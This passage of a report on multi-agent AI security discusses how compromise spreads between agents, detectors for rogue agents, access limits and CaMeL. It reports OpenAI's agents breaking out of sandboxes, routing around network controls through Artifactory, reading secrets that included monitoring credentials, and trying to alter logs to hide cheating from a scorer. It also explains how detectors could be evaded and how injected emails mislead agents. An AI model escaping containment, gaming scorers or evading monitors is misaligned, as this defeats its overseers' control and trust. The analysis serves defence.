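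Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat groups and 23.7% in chains. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 9.2% and 12.1% for two ways of introducing errors. It doesn't explain the difference, but the ranking is the same throughout. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' smaller losses to the agent at the top, which saw several answers to the same question and could reject the bad one. In a chain, the next agent had only the faulty result to work from.

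The faulty agent's position also mattered. In two systems, a faulty agent that handed out work did more damage than one that carried it out. A hierarchy may therefore limit the harm from a compromised subordinate while making the agent at the top a more valuable target. The researchers tested only two systems of each type, so some of the differences may come from the particular systems rather than their structure.

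Later work does not confirm the ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Flat groups still completed 53.0% of their tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents harmful requests from a user and counted how many they carried out. The safest arrangement depended on the kind of task.

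| Study and problem | Measure | Chain | Flat group | Hierarchy or central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: one faulty agent | Performance lost | 23.7% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues: disrupted messages | Tasks completed | 3.3% | 53.0% | 3.2% |
| Hagag and colleagues: harmful requests, web browser | Harmful tasks completed | 16.0% | 7.0% | 31.0% |
| The same, programming | Harmful tasks completed | 42.5% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
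| The same, desktop computer | Harmful tasks completed | 15.9% | 13.6% | 9.1% |

These studies measured different things, and only Huang and colleagues put a faulty agent in the group. Hagag and colleagues' figures are for GPT-4o. The much newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the programming tasks, however the researchers divided the roles. The desktop test had only 44 harmful tasks, so the gap there between chains and flat groups amounts to one task.

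Still, chains never performed best in these studies, and the explanations all concern what each agent can see. In the browser test, a central coordinator split a harmful request into single clicks and form entries that looked harmless to the agents performing them, while agents in a flat group saw the whole goal and could refuse. In the programming test, each agent in the chain received what looked like a normal specification from the one before. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the flat group's advantage to the point where evidence passes to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. If a message failed there, a flat group often had another route to the same evidence. At earlier stages, the three arrangements did almost equally well.

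This also helps reconcile the findings of Zhou and colleagues with those of Huang and colleagues. The hierarchies that coped well in the earlier study gave the top agent several independent answers, so it too had a second source. *MA-Mesh* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its system lost the most accuracy on a set of tasks where it mostly merged parallel results, since one bad result could corrupt the combined answer. It lost the least where agents mostly reasoned separately and then debated. The tasks also differed, so the arrangement may explain only part of the gap. It is probably more useful for an operator to ask whether the deciding agent has a second source than whether the group is a chain or a hierarchy.

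### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists predict whether a disease will spread from the average number of people that each case infects. The same number, R, works as a rough guide for agents:

R = contacts per hour × chance of adoption × hours before removal

Suppose a compromised agent contacts six others an hour, each contact has a 10% chance of passing on the hostile behaviour, and somebody removes the agent after five hours. The average number of agents it compromises is then R = 6 × 0.1 × 5 = 3. If each of those compromises three more, and so on, the total after five rounds is 364, including the first agent. The chance that the outbreak dies out early by luck is about 5%.

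If removal takes one hour instead of five, R is 0.6. The average total is then

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

In just over half of such cases, the first agent infects no others. In this example, R reaches the threshold of 1 when removal takes 100 minutes. If the agent contacted 60 others an hour, operators would have to remove it within ten minutes to keep R below 1, which is probably too soon for a person to investigate first. Operators can also lower the other two factors. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* suggests limiting how many agents a message can reach and having agents treat each other's messages as information rather than instructions.

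With Morris II, about one in five emails from an affected assistant carried the text onwards. If the assistant wrote ten emails a day, all to people with similar assistants, R would pass 1 after half a day. If only one recipient in ten had such an assistant, that would take five days.

The model leaves out several factors. It assumes that agents infect one another one contact at a time, but a single post on a shared board, like the one OpenAI's agents used, can reach every reader. The post also stays up after its author is removed, so it can keep infecting other agents. Averaging the number of contacts hides the difference between a specialist that talks to two agents and a coordinator that talks to all of them. In a small group, R falls as the agents run out of uninfected neighbours, but a cleaned agent may read the same file and become infected again.

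R also measures spread, not damage. In the example of the three office agents, the attacker needed the records agent to carry out only one request. An outbreak that stops at two agents can still be serious if the second one has access to the payroll.

### Why copies of one model may fail together

The model's most important omission is the similarity between agents. It treats each contact as a separate draw, so a 10% chance of adoption means that one agent in ten gives way. In practice, a company often runs all its agents on the same language model, perhaps with similar instructions, so a message that works on one agent is likely to work on the rest.

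In the extreme case, every copy of the model responds to a given message in the same way, so the message has a 10% chance of working on all of them and otherwise fails on all of them. With six contacts an hour and removal after one hour, R is 6 if the message works and 0 if it fails. The average R is still 0.6, but instead of an expected two or three affected agents, there is a one-in-ten chance that almost the whole group is compromised. Real groups fall between this case and one in which each contact succeeds or fails independently, because agents with different roles and memories read different text.

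The same problem undermines voting. If three reviewers each miss 10% of bad results independently, all three miss the same one only 0.1% of the time. If they share a blind spot, all three may miss it up to 10% of the time. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement between agents does not by itself establish independent support, since a shared model, shared instructions or one poisoned document can produce it. A classic result from computer science guarantees reliable agreement only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. Seven agents can therefore tolerate two bad ones but not three, and a single message that compromises all seven would exceed that limit.

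### When checking by other agents helps

Under the right conditions, checking messages can undo most of the damage a faulty agent causes. Huang and colleagues added an agent that reviewed and corrected every message, and also told the other agents to challenge what they received. One of their chains scored 76.2 on a programming test without a faulty agent and 43.3 with one. Adding both checks raised the score to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

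The agents in that experiment ran on the same model, so copies of a model can be useful reviewers of each other. The fault was in one agent's instructions, so the others could still recognise a mistake. If the fault had been a backdoor in the model itself, or a message that worked on every copy, the inspector would probably have been affected too. Using a different model for the inspector should help in those cases, though models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses.

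Checking also works better when the reviewer can test a result instead of reading about it. One of the six systems ran its code through an outside program, and simple coding errors did it little harm. But a comment stating that a bug had been fixed could lead all six systems to accept faulty code. Even a careful review of each claim would miss some deception. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a series of true statements led a group of agents to a false conclusion.

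A reviewer can't correct an error it has no way to see. Zhou and colleagues found that about a fifth of failures produced no immediate sign of trouble, and that this share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. Their methods for recovering lost evidence worked only if the agents could still reach a trustworthy source by an unaffected route. For example, a reviewer that reads only the mail agent's summary of an invoice will approve a false account number that it could have caught by opening the original.

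An inspector that reads every message also reads every hostile one. Huang and colleagues' faulty agents only made mistakes, and none tried to take over the inspector. If a message contained text that gets agents to copy it, the inspector might become the carrier with the most connections in the group, particularly if other agents accept its corrections without question.

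## Finding a rogue agent among working ones

An agent that reviews other agents' messages can miss a hostile message or be deceived by it, so operators also need ways to find a rogue agent from outside the group. A detector can use records of each agent's actions, the messages between agents, an agent's answers to questions or the activity inside its model. In laboratory tests, the best detectors catch more than 90% of compromised agents but also flag several percent of harmless ones. At that rate, a company that runs thousands of agents, very few of them rogue, would get far too many false alarms.

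### Why a rogue agent looks like the others

Much security software looks for outsiders, such as an unknown program or a login from a strange place, but a rogue agent is usually a program the company installed, working under an account the company gave it. In Artifactory, the package store that became a message board, OpenAI traced the first file left by an agent to 20 April 2026, three weeks before the first message appeared. Many agents shared credentials, so the account name alone could not show which one had written a file.

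Each step can also look harmless. When the mail agent asked the records agent for an employee's address and forwarded it to an attacker, both agents did things they were allowed to do. Checking only the final result can miss errors too. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents escape-room puzzles in which every step has a known correct answer. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the wrong steps occurred in puzzles that the team still solved.

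A detector that compares agents with their usual behaviour needs that behaviour to stay fairly stable, but agents keep getting new tasks, tools and models. In the escape rooms, DeepSeek-R1 always chose the right puzzle to work on next but picked out the relevant clue only 46.2% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose the right puzzle 65.6% of the time and the relevant clue 98.3% of the time. If a company replaced one model with the other, its agents' typical mistakes would suddenly change, even though none of the agents had gone rogue.

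Operators can rely on records of agents' actions only if those agents cannot reach them, and some agents try to interfere with them. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic scorer. None of the attempts it examined changed the logs its monitors use. But during the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from a company store, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to stop the tool from detecting its actions.

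Harm can also be spread across a team so that no single agent stands out. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a team of six agents normally and then again after an attack on one agent's tool. It summarised each agent's state as a list of numbers and compared the two runs. No agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the team's combined state changed by 51.78%. The size of this gap depends on how the paper combined the states. If it had placed the six lists side by side, the combined state could not have changed by more than 3% either.

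Evidence of a rogue agent may be spread across several organisations. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had a record of the attack and OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, but neither company connected the two for days. Yang and colleagues point out that an observer who sees only part of a system can miss behaviour that runs through several agents, a shared memory or a long series of steps. Seeing more of the system helps, but the observer must then be trusted with a great deal of private data. Two compromised agents can also hide signals to each other in messages that follow every rule of the system.

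### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose the agents at a large company complete 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are rogue. A detector that catches 90% of rogue sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would find 9 of the 10, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless sessions. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 21 people working eight hours a day to check them all.

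In general, the share of alarms that are real is

r × d ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of sessions that are rogue, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Half the alarms are real when the true and false alarms are equal in number, so f must be 0.0001 × 0.9 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.009%.

| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
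|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | about 9 | 50% |

Catching more rogue sessions barely changes this. A detector that found all 10 but still flagged 1% of harmless sessions would produce about 1,010 alarms instead of 1,009. If the detector judges every step separately, the false-positive rate has to be even lower, at about 0.00018% per step for a session of 50 steps.

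Only a large test can show that a detector is this precise. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.009% would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in about 33,000 harmless sessions. A tester would therefore need at least that many harmless sessions without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.009%.

A company can also run a second detector on the sessions the first one flags. If the second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 8 rogue sessions and 10 harmless ones would reach a person each day. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because an unusual but legitimate job is likely to set off both detectors.

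### Comparing an agent with normal behaviour

The simplest detectors keep a baseline, a statistical description of what an agent normally does. Suppose the records agent opens 20 files on a typical day, and on half of all days the number is within 4 of that. A common rule sets the limit at

20 + 3 × 1.4826 × 4 ≈ 38

The factor 1.4826 converts the typical deviation of 4 into an estimate of the standard deviation, and the 3 sets how sensitive the alarm is. This limit would catch an agent that copied hundreds of files overnight but miss one that copied ten extra files a day, and it would raise a false alarm during the annual audit.

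More elaborate baselines combine many measurements, such as response times, message length in tokens and numerical summaries of the text, to score how unusual each action is. They require logs and messages but no access to the model's internals.

Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors, including several of this kind, on 17,180 actions from the escape rooms. The agents ran on five models, and 19.68% of their actions were wrong. The researchers mainly measured the chance that a detector scores a wrong action higher than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

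Without any labelled examples, only language models asked to judge the actions did better than guessing, scoring 0.54 to 0.60. Detectors that learned from correct actions alone scored from 0.42 to 0.70, with the lowest doing worse than guessing. The best score rose to 0.80 when the researchers labelled 5% of the wrong actions used in training, which would be about 135 examples. With every action labelled, the best score was 0.88.

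A company looking for rogue agents usually has few confirmed cases to learn from, and the next attack may not resemble the last. Its situation is therefore closer to the conditions that produced the weaker results. Language models could help judge some cases without labelled examples, but they cost about 100 times as much to run as conventional detectors.

The detectors also tended to raise the alarm late. When one mistake led to others, they were slightly less likely to catch the first mistake than a similar one that occurred alone. They caught mistakes in the middle of such a chain more often, by up to 12 percentage points. Planning mistakes were the hardest to detect, with an average score of 0.51. An agent that has adopted the wrong goal may be making this kind of mistake, while each of its later actions follows sensibly from the plan.

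Ma and colleagues studied honest errors in puzzles, not attacks or working company systems. A rogue agent could be easier to spot than a mistaken one if it opens unusual files, or harder if an attacker keeps its actions ordinary. Their main measure does not give the false-positive rate of a detector in use, and they did not test what happens when an alarm interrupts an agent's work.

### Treating the group as a graph

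Some detectors assess an agent partly by the agents it exchanges messages with. They represent the group as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line for each route that messages take. A graph neural network, a model designed for such data, starts with a numerical summary of each agent's output and combines it with the summaries of that agent's neighbours. After two rounds of this, each summary also reflects agents two steps away, so the detector can flag a statement that looks reasonable alone but conflicts with the rest of the conversation.

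G-Safeguard, a detector from 2025, trains on conversations in which researchers have labelled the compromised agents. BlindGuard, also from 2025, trains without labelled attacks. Both cut off the agents they flag. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes XG-Guard, which compares each agent with the theme of the current conversation. It scores both whole sentences and individual tokens, which can help an investigator see why it flagged an agent. XG-Guard should adapt to new topics better than a detector with a fixed baseline, but an agent that stays on topic while giving a false account number would probably be harder to catch.

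These methods need the agents' messages and a map of who talks to whom, but no access to the models' internals. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared G-Safeguard and BlindGuard with their own detector, AcMAS, which reads a model's internal activity, in *When Agents Go Rogue*. They compromised up to 40% of the agents with disguised instructions, altered tool results or poisoned memories. The agents worked in fixed rounds in some tests and at their own pace in others.

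| Detector | Compromised agents caught: rounds, own pace | Harmless agents flagged: rounds, own pace | Tasks finished under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82%, 49–55% | 20–26%, 45–50% | 83% | 13% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63%, 37–42% | 30–35%, 52–56% | 78% | 22% |
| AcMAS | 93–95%, 92–94% | 4–6%, 5–7% | 98% | 3% |

Without a defence, about 88% of the attacks succeeded, so both graph detectors prevented most of the harm, but they also flagged many harmless agents. When agents worked at their own pace, as they do in many practical systems, BlindGuard flagged harmless agents more often than compromised ones. Xu and colleagues blame the assumption that all agents speak in rounds. If messages arrive late or in a different order, the graph no longer resembles those the detector was trained on.

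Xu and colleagues had a stake in the comparison, and the graph detectors' results varied widely between runs. G-Safeguard looks better in Ma and colleagues' study, where it scored 0.83 in the escape rooms with full labels and 0.80 with 5% of the wrong actions labelled. The two studies measured different things and share some authors. Ma and colleagues did not include AcMAS among their 25 detectors, so there is no second set of results for it.

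Removing a flagged agent can considerably disrupt the team's work. In one test, five specialist agents answered questions that needed facts from several documents. The team normally finished 96% of its tasks, but only 68% when G-Safeguard removed the agents it flagged. Without the agent that retrieves documents, the one that writes the answer has no documents to work from.

Shi and colleagues designed SAIGuard to stop a message before it can do harm. It represents the group numerically, using each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages. When a new message arrives, a graph network estimates how it would change the group over several rounds. A second network, trained only on normal runs, then reconstructs the predicted state. The reconstruction error is large if the state is unlike those in the training data, so SAIGuard treats a large error as a warning. It blocks suspicious messages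 from outside the group and asks agents to rewrite suspicious messages sent within it. Shi and colleagues report fewer successful attacks and less disruption to the group's work than with detectors that remove agents.

SAIGuard raises an alarm if the error is too large for the whole group or for any one agent. This helps detect harm that is spread thinly, but it makes false alarms more likely in large groups. If a harmless message had a 1% chance of exceeding the limit for each agent independently, it would trigger an alarm about 6% of the time in a group of six and 55% of the time in a group of 80. Like Xu and colleagues, Shi and colleagues used benchmark tasks rather than systems in everyday use.

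### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. AcMAS takes the activations from the model's last layer at the end of each response. Before use, it averages those from about 100 normal responses to get a reference, μ. It then compares each new set of activations, h, with this reference:

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a deviation score δ of 0 means the closest possible match. In the main experiments, AcMAS flagged an agent when δ exceeded 0.12.

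Instead of removing the agent, AcMAS moves its activations towards the reference and has the model produce the response again. The strength of the correction, λ, depends on the deviation:

λ = (δ − 0.12) ÷ (0.35 − 0.12), limited to between 0 and 1

corrected h = h + λ(μ − h)

An agent with a deviation of 0.20 gets a correction of about 0.35, which moves its activations roughly a third of the way to the reference. At a deviation of 0.35 or more, the reference replaces them completely.

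In tests with four open-weight models and teams of 8 to 80 agents, AcMAS identified agents correctly more than 97% of the time. On a set of common-sense questions, the teams answered 98.9% correctly without an attack and 16.1% under attack. Correction by AcMAS raised the score under attack to 98.6%, compared with 78.9% for G-Safeguard. Checking a response took about three milliseconds, and correcting one made the model take 12.4% longer to respond.

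A false-positive rate of 5% would still mean about 5,000 false alarms a day at the company with 100,000 sessions. These would be less disruptive than the graph detectors' false alarms, because AcMAS only slightly corrects a harmless agent that is just over the limit. But it would be altering the work of thousands of harmless agents, and the operator would need to know that the corrections didn't introduce errors.

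A more serious problem appears when the work changes. An office agent, for example, may move from invoices to travel bookings to contracts in a single morning. Xu and colleagues built the reference from the common-sense questions and then gave the agents tasks that used tools. AcMAS flagged every harmless agent. It still flagged all of them after the researchers added 100 normal examples of the new work, and its false-positive rate fell to 7% only after 300. Building a new reference would take just 50 to 100 examples, but somebody has to notice that the work has changed and be sure the new examples are clean.

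If an ordinary change of task looks like an attack to AcMAS, its score may measure unfamiliar text more than harmful reasoning. In Xu and colleagues' memory-poisoning example, the compromised agents received extra passages and an instruction to persuade the others, while the normal agents received neither. Some of the detector's accuracy may come from recognising these differences in the input. A fair test would give harmless agents equally unusual instructions. It is also unclear why replacing an agent's activations with an average should lead it to the right answer to a particular question.

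An attacker who knew about AcMAS could try to change an agent gradually. When agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates its reference with the activations of agents it classifies as normal, giving the new activations a weight of 30%. A compromised agent that stayed just under the detection limit could slowly shift the reference towards its own activations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve this problem.

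AcMAS works only if the operator can read the model's internal activity, known as its activations. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can do this, but one that pays to use Claude or GPT over the internet cannot. The providers could run the check themselves, and Xu and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI already study activations for signs of deception. Nobody has reported a test of AcMAS on agents doing real work.

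### Questioning a suspected agent

An operator who cannot see inside a model can still read what it writes and ask it questions. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentXposed, a detector that does both. A language model reads each agent's role and early messages and scores the agent from 1 to 10 on six traits, including honesty and humility, taken from the HEXACO model of human personality. It updates the scores as the conversation continues. If an agent's scores change by more than one point on average, AgentXposed questions the agent in a style adapted from a police interrogation method, basing its questions on the agent's earlier answers. It names a suspect based on how far the scores have moved.

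The researchers planted one saboteur in each team. The saboteur might argue for an inferior solution, shift the discussion to a different problem, present false information as common knowledge, or waste time with needless analysis. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, was the evaluator. The detection tests used conversations about multiple-choice questions.

AgentXposed caught between 56% and 78% of the saboteurs, and between 75% and 84% of its accusations were correct. These percentages fit a test with 80 saboteurs in each condition, in which AgentXposed would have caught 62 and accused 12 harmless agents at best, and caught 45 and accused 14 at worst. Xie and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, but it would be about 5 or 6% if each team had three harmless members. So many of the accusations were correct only because every team contained a saboteur.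 If only one team in 10,000 did, nearly all the accusations would be false.

The time-wasting agent was the hardest to detect. It hardly affected the answers, but it increased token use by 68% on one set of questions. A simple token limit might therefore work better against it than a personality profile. AgentXposed was better at detecting agents that disrupted the work openly, such as by confidently stating false facts.

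The method looks mainly for changes in an agent, but these saboteurs were hostile from the beginning, so the first profile may already have been of a saboteur. The agents' answers to questions are also doubtful evidence, like the Replit agent's account of itself, and a harmless agent might "confess" under pressure.

The effect on ordinary work depends on how the operator treats a suspected agent. Removing it improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points on several sets of knowledge and arithmetic questions, but worsened results in programming. Reminding the agent of its role and task, rather than removing it, improved programming results by 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that programming teams benefit from having more members, even when one has caused trouble.

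### Predicting failure from uncertainty

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) uses "rogue" for an agent that becomes confused and causes its group to fail. None of the agents in the study was malicious or compromised. The monitor looks for signs that an agent is unsure of its next action. These signs may appear before the action does any damage.

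A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how evenly these probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a model gives two suspects in a detective game a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1, but it falls to about 0.08 if the model gives one 99% and the other 1%. The monitor combines entropy with two related measures and the number of turns taken so far. It learns from past games which values tend to precede a failure, and restarts the conversation when the estimated chance of success falls too low. The monitor needs only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so the researchers could also test it on GPT-4o, a commercial model whose internal activity they could not see.

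In the detective game, agents had to combine what they knew to identify a culprit. The monitor raised their success rate by 4.1 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the version of the game. The worst monitor the researchers trained raised it by only about 2 points, which suggests that restarting at the right moment mattered more than having another try. In a fishing game where agents shared a limited stock, groups of agents using one model kept the stock alive in 55% of games with the monitor, compared with 35% without it. With only 20 games and margins of error of about 20 points either way, this gain may be due to chance.

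The restarts made the detective games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long. Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 cases in which the monitor had intervened and found a clear fault, most often false information, in 76% of them. The other 24% of alarms seemed unnecessary, but we can infer little from this about how often the monitor would interrupt a group that was doing well. A restart also works only before an agent has done something irreversible. In the fishing game, the agents could repeat their last discussion but could not return fish they had already caught.

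A monitor of this kind could save a company from many ordinary failures, but it seems poorly suited to finding a rogue agent that is sure of what it is doing. The agent with the false note about an auditor would send out the salary list without hesitation, because everything in its memory supports the decision. OpenAI's agents often wrote that they were breaking the rules and carried on, so their written reasoning might have exposed them even though a check for uncertainty would not have.

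### OpenAI's test in hindsight

OpenAI uses language models to check its agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI focused this monitoring on its staff's coding agents. It has since extended it to training runs and evaluations. OpenAI says the current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

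The claim is plausible. The agents had been using their new message board for three days before they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so there was time for a warning. They were also unusually easy to catch in this way, because they described their plans and deceptions explicitly in their reasoning. There were also many of them, 53 within the board's first three hours. A monitor with only a 5% chance of detecting a single rogue agent would have had a 93% chance of detecting at least one of the 53, if its chance of detecting each was independent of the others.

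OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks an agent's request to use a tool that needs special permission. In preliminary experiments on records of the intrusion, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI already offered auto-review to customers before the intrusion but had left it out of the evaluations.

The result for the reasoning monitor is harder to interpret. OpenAI revised the monitor after the intrusion, when its staff knew what the agents had done and how they had described it, and it is much easier to design an alarm for a known incident than for a future one. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate, and a monitor that paged the security team about every session would have passed the same test. Because OpenAI runs tens of thousands of agents in a single set of experiments, even a low rate could produce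 many false alarms. Nobody outside the company has reported checking the result.

Paging the security team also doesn't guarantee that it will decide to act, as OpenAI's response to the June alarm showed. It is clear in hindsight which alarm mattered, but that alarm may be one of hundreds on the day it goes off.

A test in advance would begin once the monitor and its alarm threshold were final. People who had not built the monitor would hide rogue sessions among ordinary ones, then count the rogue sessions it missed and the false alarms it raised. The closest public example is METR's exercise at Anthropic, where the monitoring would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had covered the researcher's notes. This result supports OpenAI's choice to monitor reasoning, but only for agents that write their plans down.

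## Limiting what a rogue agent can reach

An alarm about a rogue agent helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Operators can also limit in advance what each agent can open, change or send, and these limits apply whether or not anyone notices a problem. However, limits strict enough to stop a rogue agent will sometimes block legitimate work by other agents.

### Identities and credentials

Giving each agent its own identity lets an operator see which agent took an action. The shared credentials at OpenAI did not allow this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that every agent have its own cryptographic keys. A register lists the approved agents and their roles, and other systems reject any agent or key that isn't on it. An impostor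 would then have to steal a key to pose as the agent that approves payments.

A separate identity doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because its keys are still valid. The guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Registers also take work to maintain, especially when agents create helper agents that need their own identities.

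Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A thief who copies a key at a random point in its life can use it for half that life on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour key. Short expiry times would also help with forgotten keys, like those that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset. They help much less if an agent can renew its own credentials or works very fast. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to a whole cluster in less than 13 hours, so a one-day credential could have stayed valid throughout.

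The Australian Signals Directorate also wants systems to check an agent's permissions at every request, because an agent checked only at start-up may keep access it should have lost. These checks slow each request slightly and make every agent depend on a central permission service.

### Least privilege and delegation

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The rule has some experimental support, since giving an agent a narrower tool stopped every attack in one of Lupinacci and colleagues' tests.

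An agent can't leak information it never receives. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, therefore recommends giving an agent only the information it may pass on. The report cites a study in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even when explicitly told to protect it. An agent can also work with placeholders, such as "salary of employee 14", which a separate program replaces with the real figures after checking that the recipient may see them.

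Delegation makes least privilege harder to enforce, because one agent's request may use another agent's access. A safer system attaches a grant to each task, which lists what the task may use. An agent can pass on all or part of its grant but can't add to it:

next agent's grant ⊆ previous agent's grant

usable access = grant ∩ role

The first line means that each grant is no wider than the one before it. The second means that an agent can do only what both its grant and its own role allow.

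Suppose a manager asks the mail agent to have a supplier's invoice paid. The mail agent passes the job to the finance agent, which asks the records agent for the supplier's bank details.

| Agent | Grant for this task | The agent's role | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | The supplier's email, its company record and one payment of up to $1,800 | Read and write email | Read that email and pass on the rest of the job |
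| Finance agent | The supplier's record and one payment of up to $1,800 | Prepare payments | Prepare that payment, but not open the mailbox |
| Records agent | The supplier's bank details, to read only | Read all company files | Read those details, but not staff files |

Now suppose the email is hostile. It asks for an employee's home address and gives a new account number for the payment. The email may fool the mail agent into passing on both the request and the number. The records agent's role covers staff files, but its grant doesn't, so the file server refuses to release the address. This prevents the confused deputy problem. The payment system will also reject the new account number if it accepts only the account on file.

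A false invoice for $1,800 from the real supplier would still be paid, because nothing in a grant shows whether the money is owed. Somebody also has to write each grant before knowing how the task will develop. A request to "deal with my inbox" needs either a very broad grant or frequent interruptions. If the model writes the grant after reading the email, the attacker can influence the grant too.

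The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents never change their own privileges, and that any delegation they start without approval have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. OWASP would forbid agents from passing privileges to each other except in workflows people defined in advance.

### Sandboxes and shared services

A sandbox isolates an agent's code on the computer where it runs, and limits on outgoing connections control which other computers the agent can contact. OWASP recommends running an agent's tools in isolated environments that cannot reach the wider network, and destroying or resetting each environment after use, so that nothing an attacker left there remains for the next task.

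Most agents need some contact with systems outside their sandbox, and every permitted destination is a possible way out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A sandbox also does little to protect people outside it, as the attack on the software maintainer Shambaugh showed.

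Two agents at OpenAI broke out of their sandboxes on 9 July 2026. According to OpenAI, each gained full control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) in which its sandbox ran. One of them then tried to reach the internet. The network controls, which were the second layer of containment, blocked the connection, but the agent got around them through Artifactory.

Agents could get around both limits through Artifactory because each limit made an exception for it. The sandboxes let agents contact Artifactory to get software packages, and the network controls let Artifactory contact the outside to supply them. An agent that could make Artifactory request something else could use its outside access, which made Artifactory a confused deputy. Artifactory also connected agents that were supposed to be working separately. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about in early July, but agents soon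 found another.

In August, OpenAI announced several changes to its network and sandboxes:

- High-risk work may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service. It can use only a service that provides stored copies of web content.
- Independent firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop agents or compromised services from changing them.
- High-risk code runs in virtual machines, with one layer of network limits around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster.
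- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still contact.

The last change most directly addresses what went wrong in July. Stored web content is also much safer than live browsing, because reading a saved page sends nothing outside. In May, agents used an earlier web-access service to create pages on Hugging Face. The drawback is that some research becomes slower or impossible, and OpenAI will consider exceptions for lower-risk work case by case.

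The new design assumes that some parts will fail and is meant to ensure that no single failure lets an agent past its limits. This works only if no service is exempt from every layer. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test the limits regularly, which seems wise, since its agents found the flaws in the old limits.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from what the agent reads

Inside a sandbox, a hostile email can still influence which of the permitted actions an agent takes. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents this by fixing the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with an example in which an agent finds Bob's address in a discussion channel and tells him that a meeting is at three:

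1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the messages, extract Bob's address, send him the time.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages. The privileged model never sees them.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns only an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
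5. Before the interpreter sends the message, a fixed rule checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

A hidden request in the channel for a month of internal mail has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning a false address for Bob. A rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop this attack, but it would also block the user's harmless request when the address is correct.

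The labels might also help against memory poisoning. If the office agent had saved the false auditor's address with a label showing that it came from a stranger's email, a rule could have stopped the agent from sending the salary list.

CaMeL can't guarantee that a summary is true, because the quarantined model still reads the hostile text. It treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers little protection against misuse. It also does little to stop a privileged model from overstepping on its own.

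### What CaMeL costs

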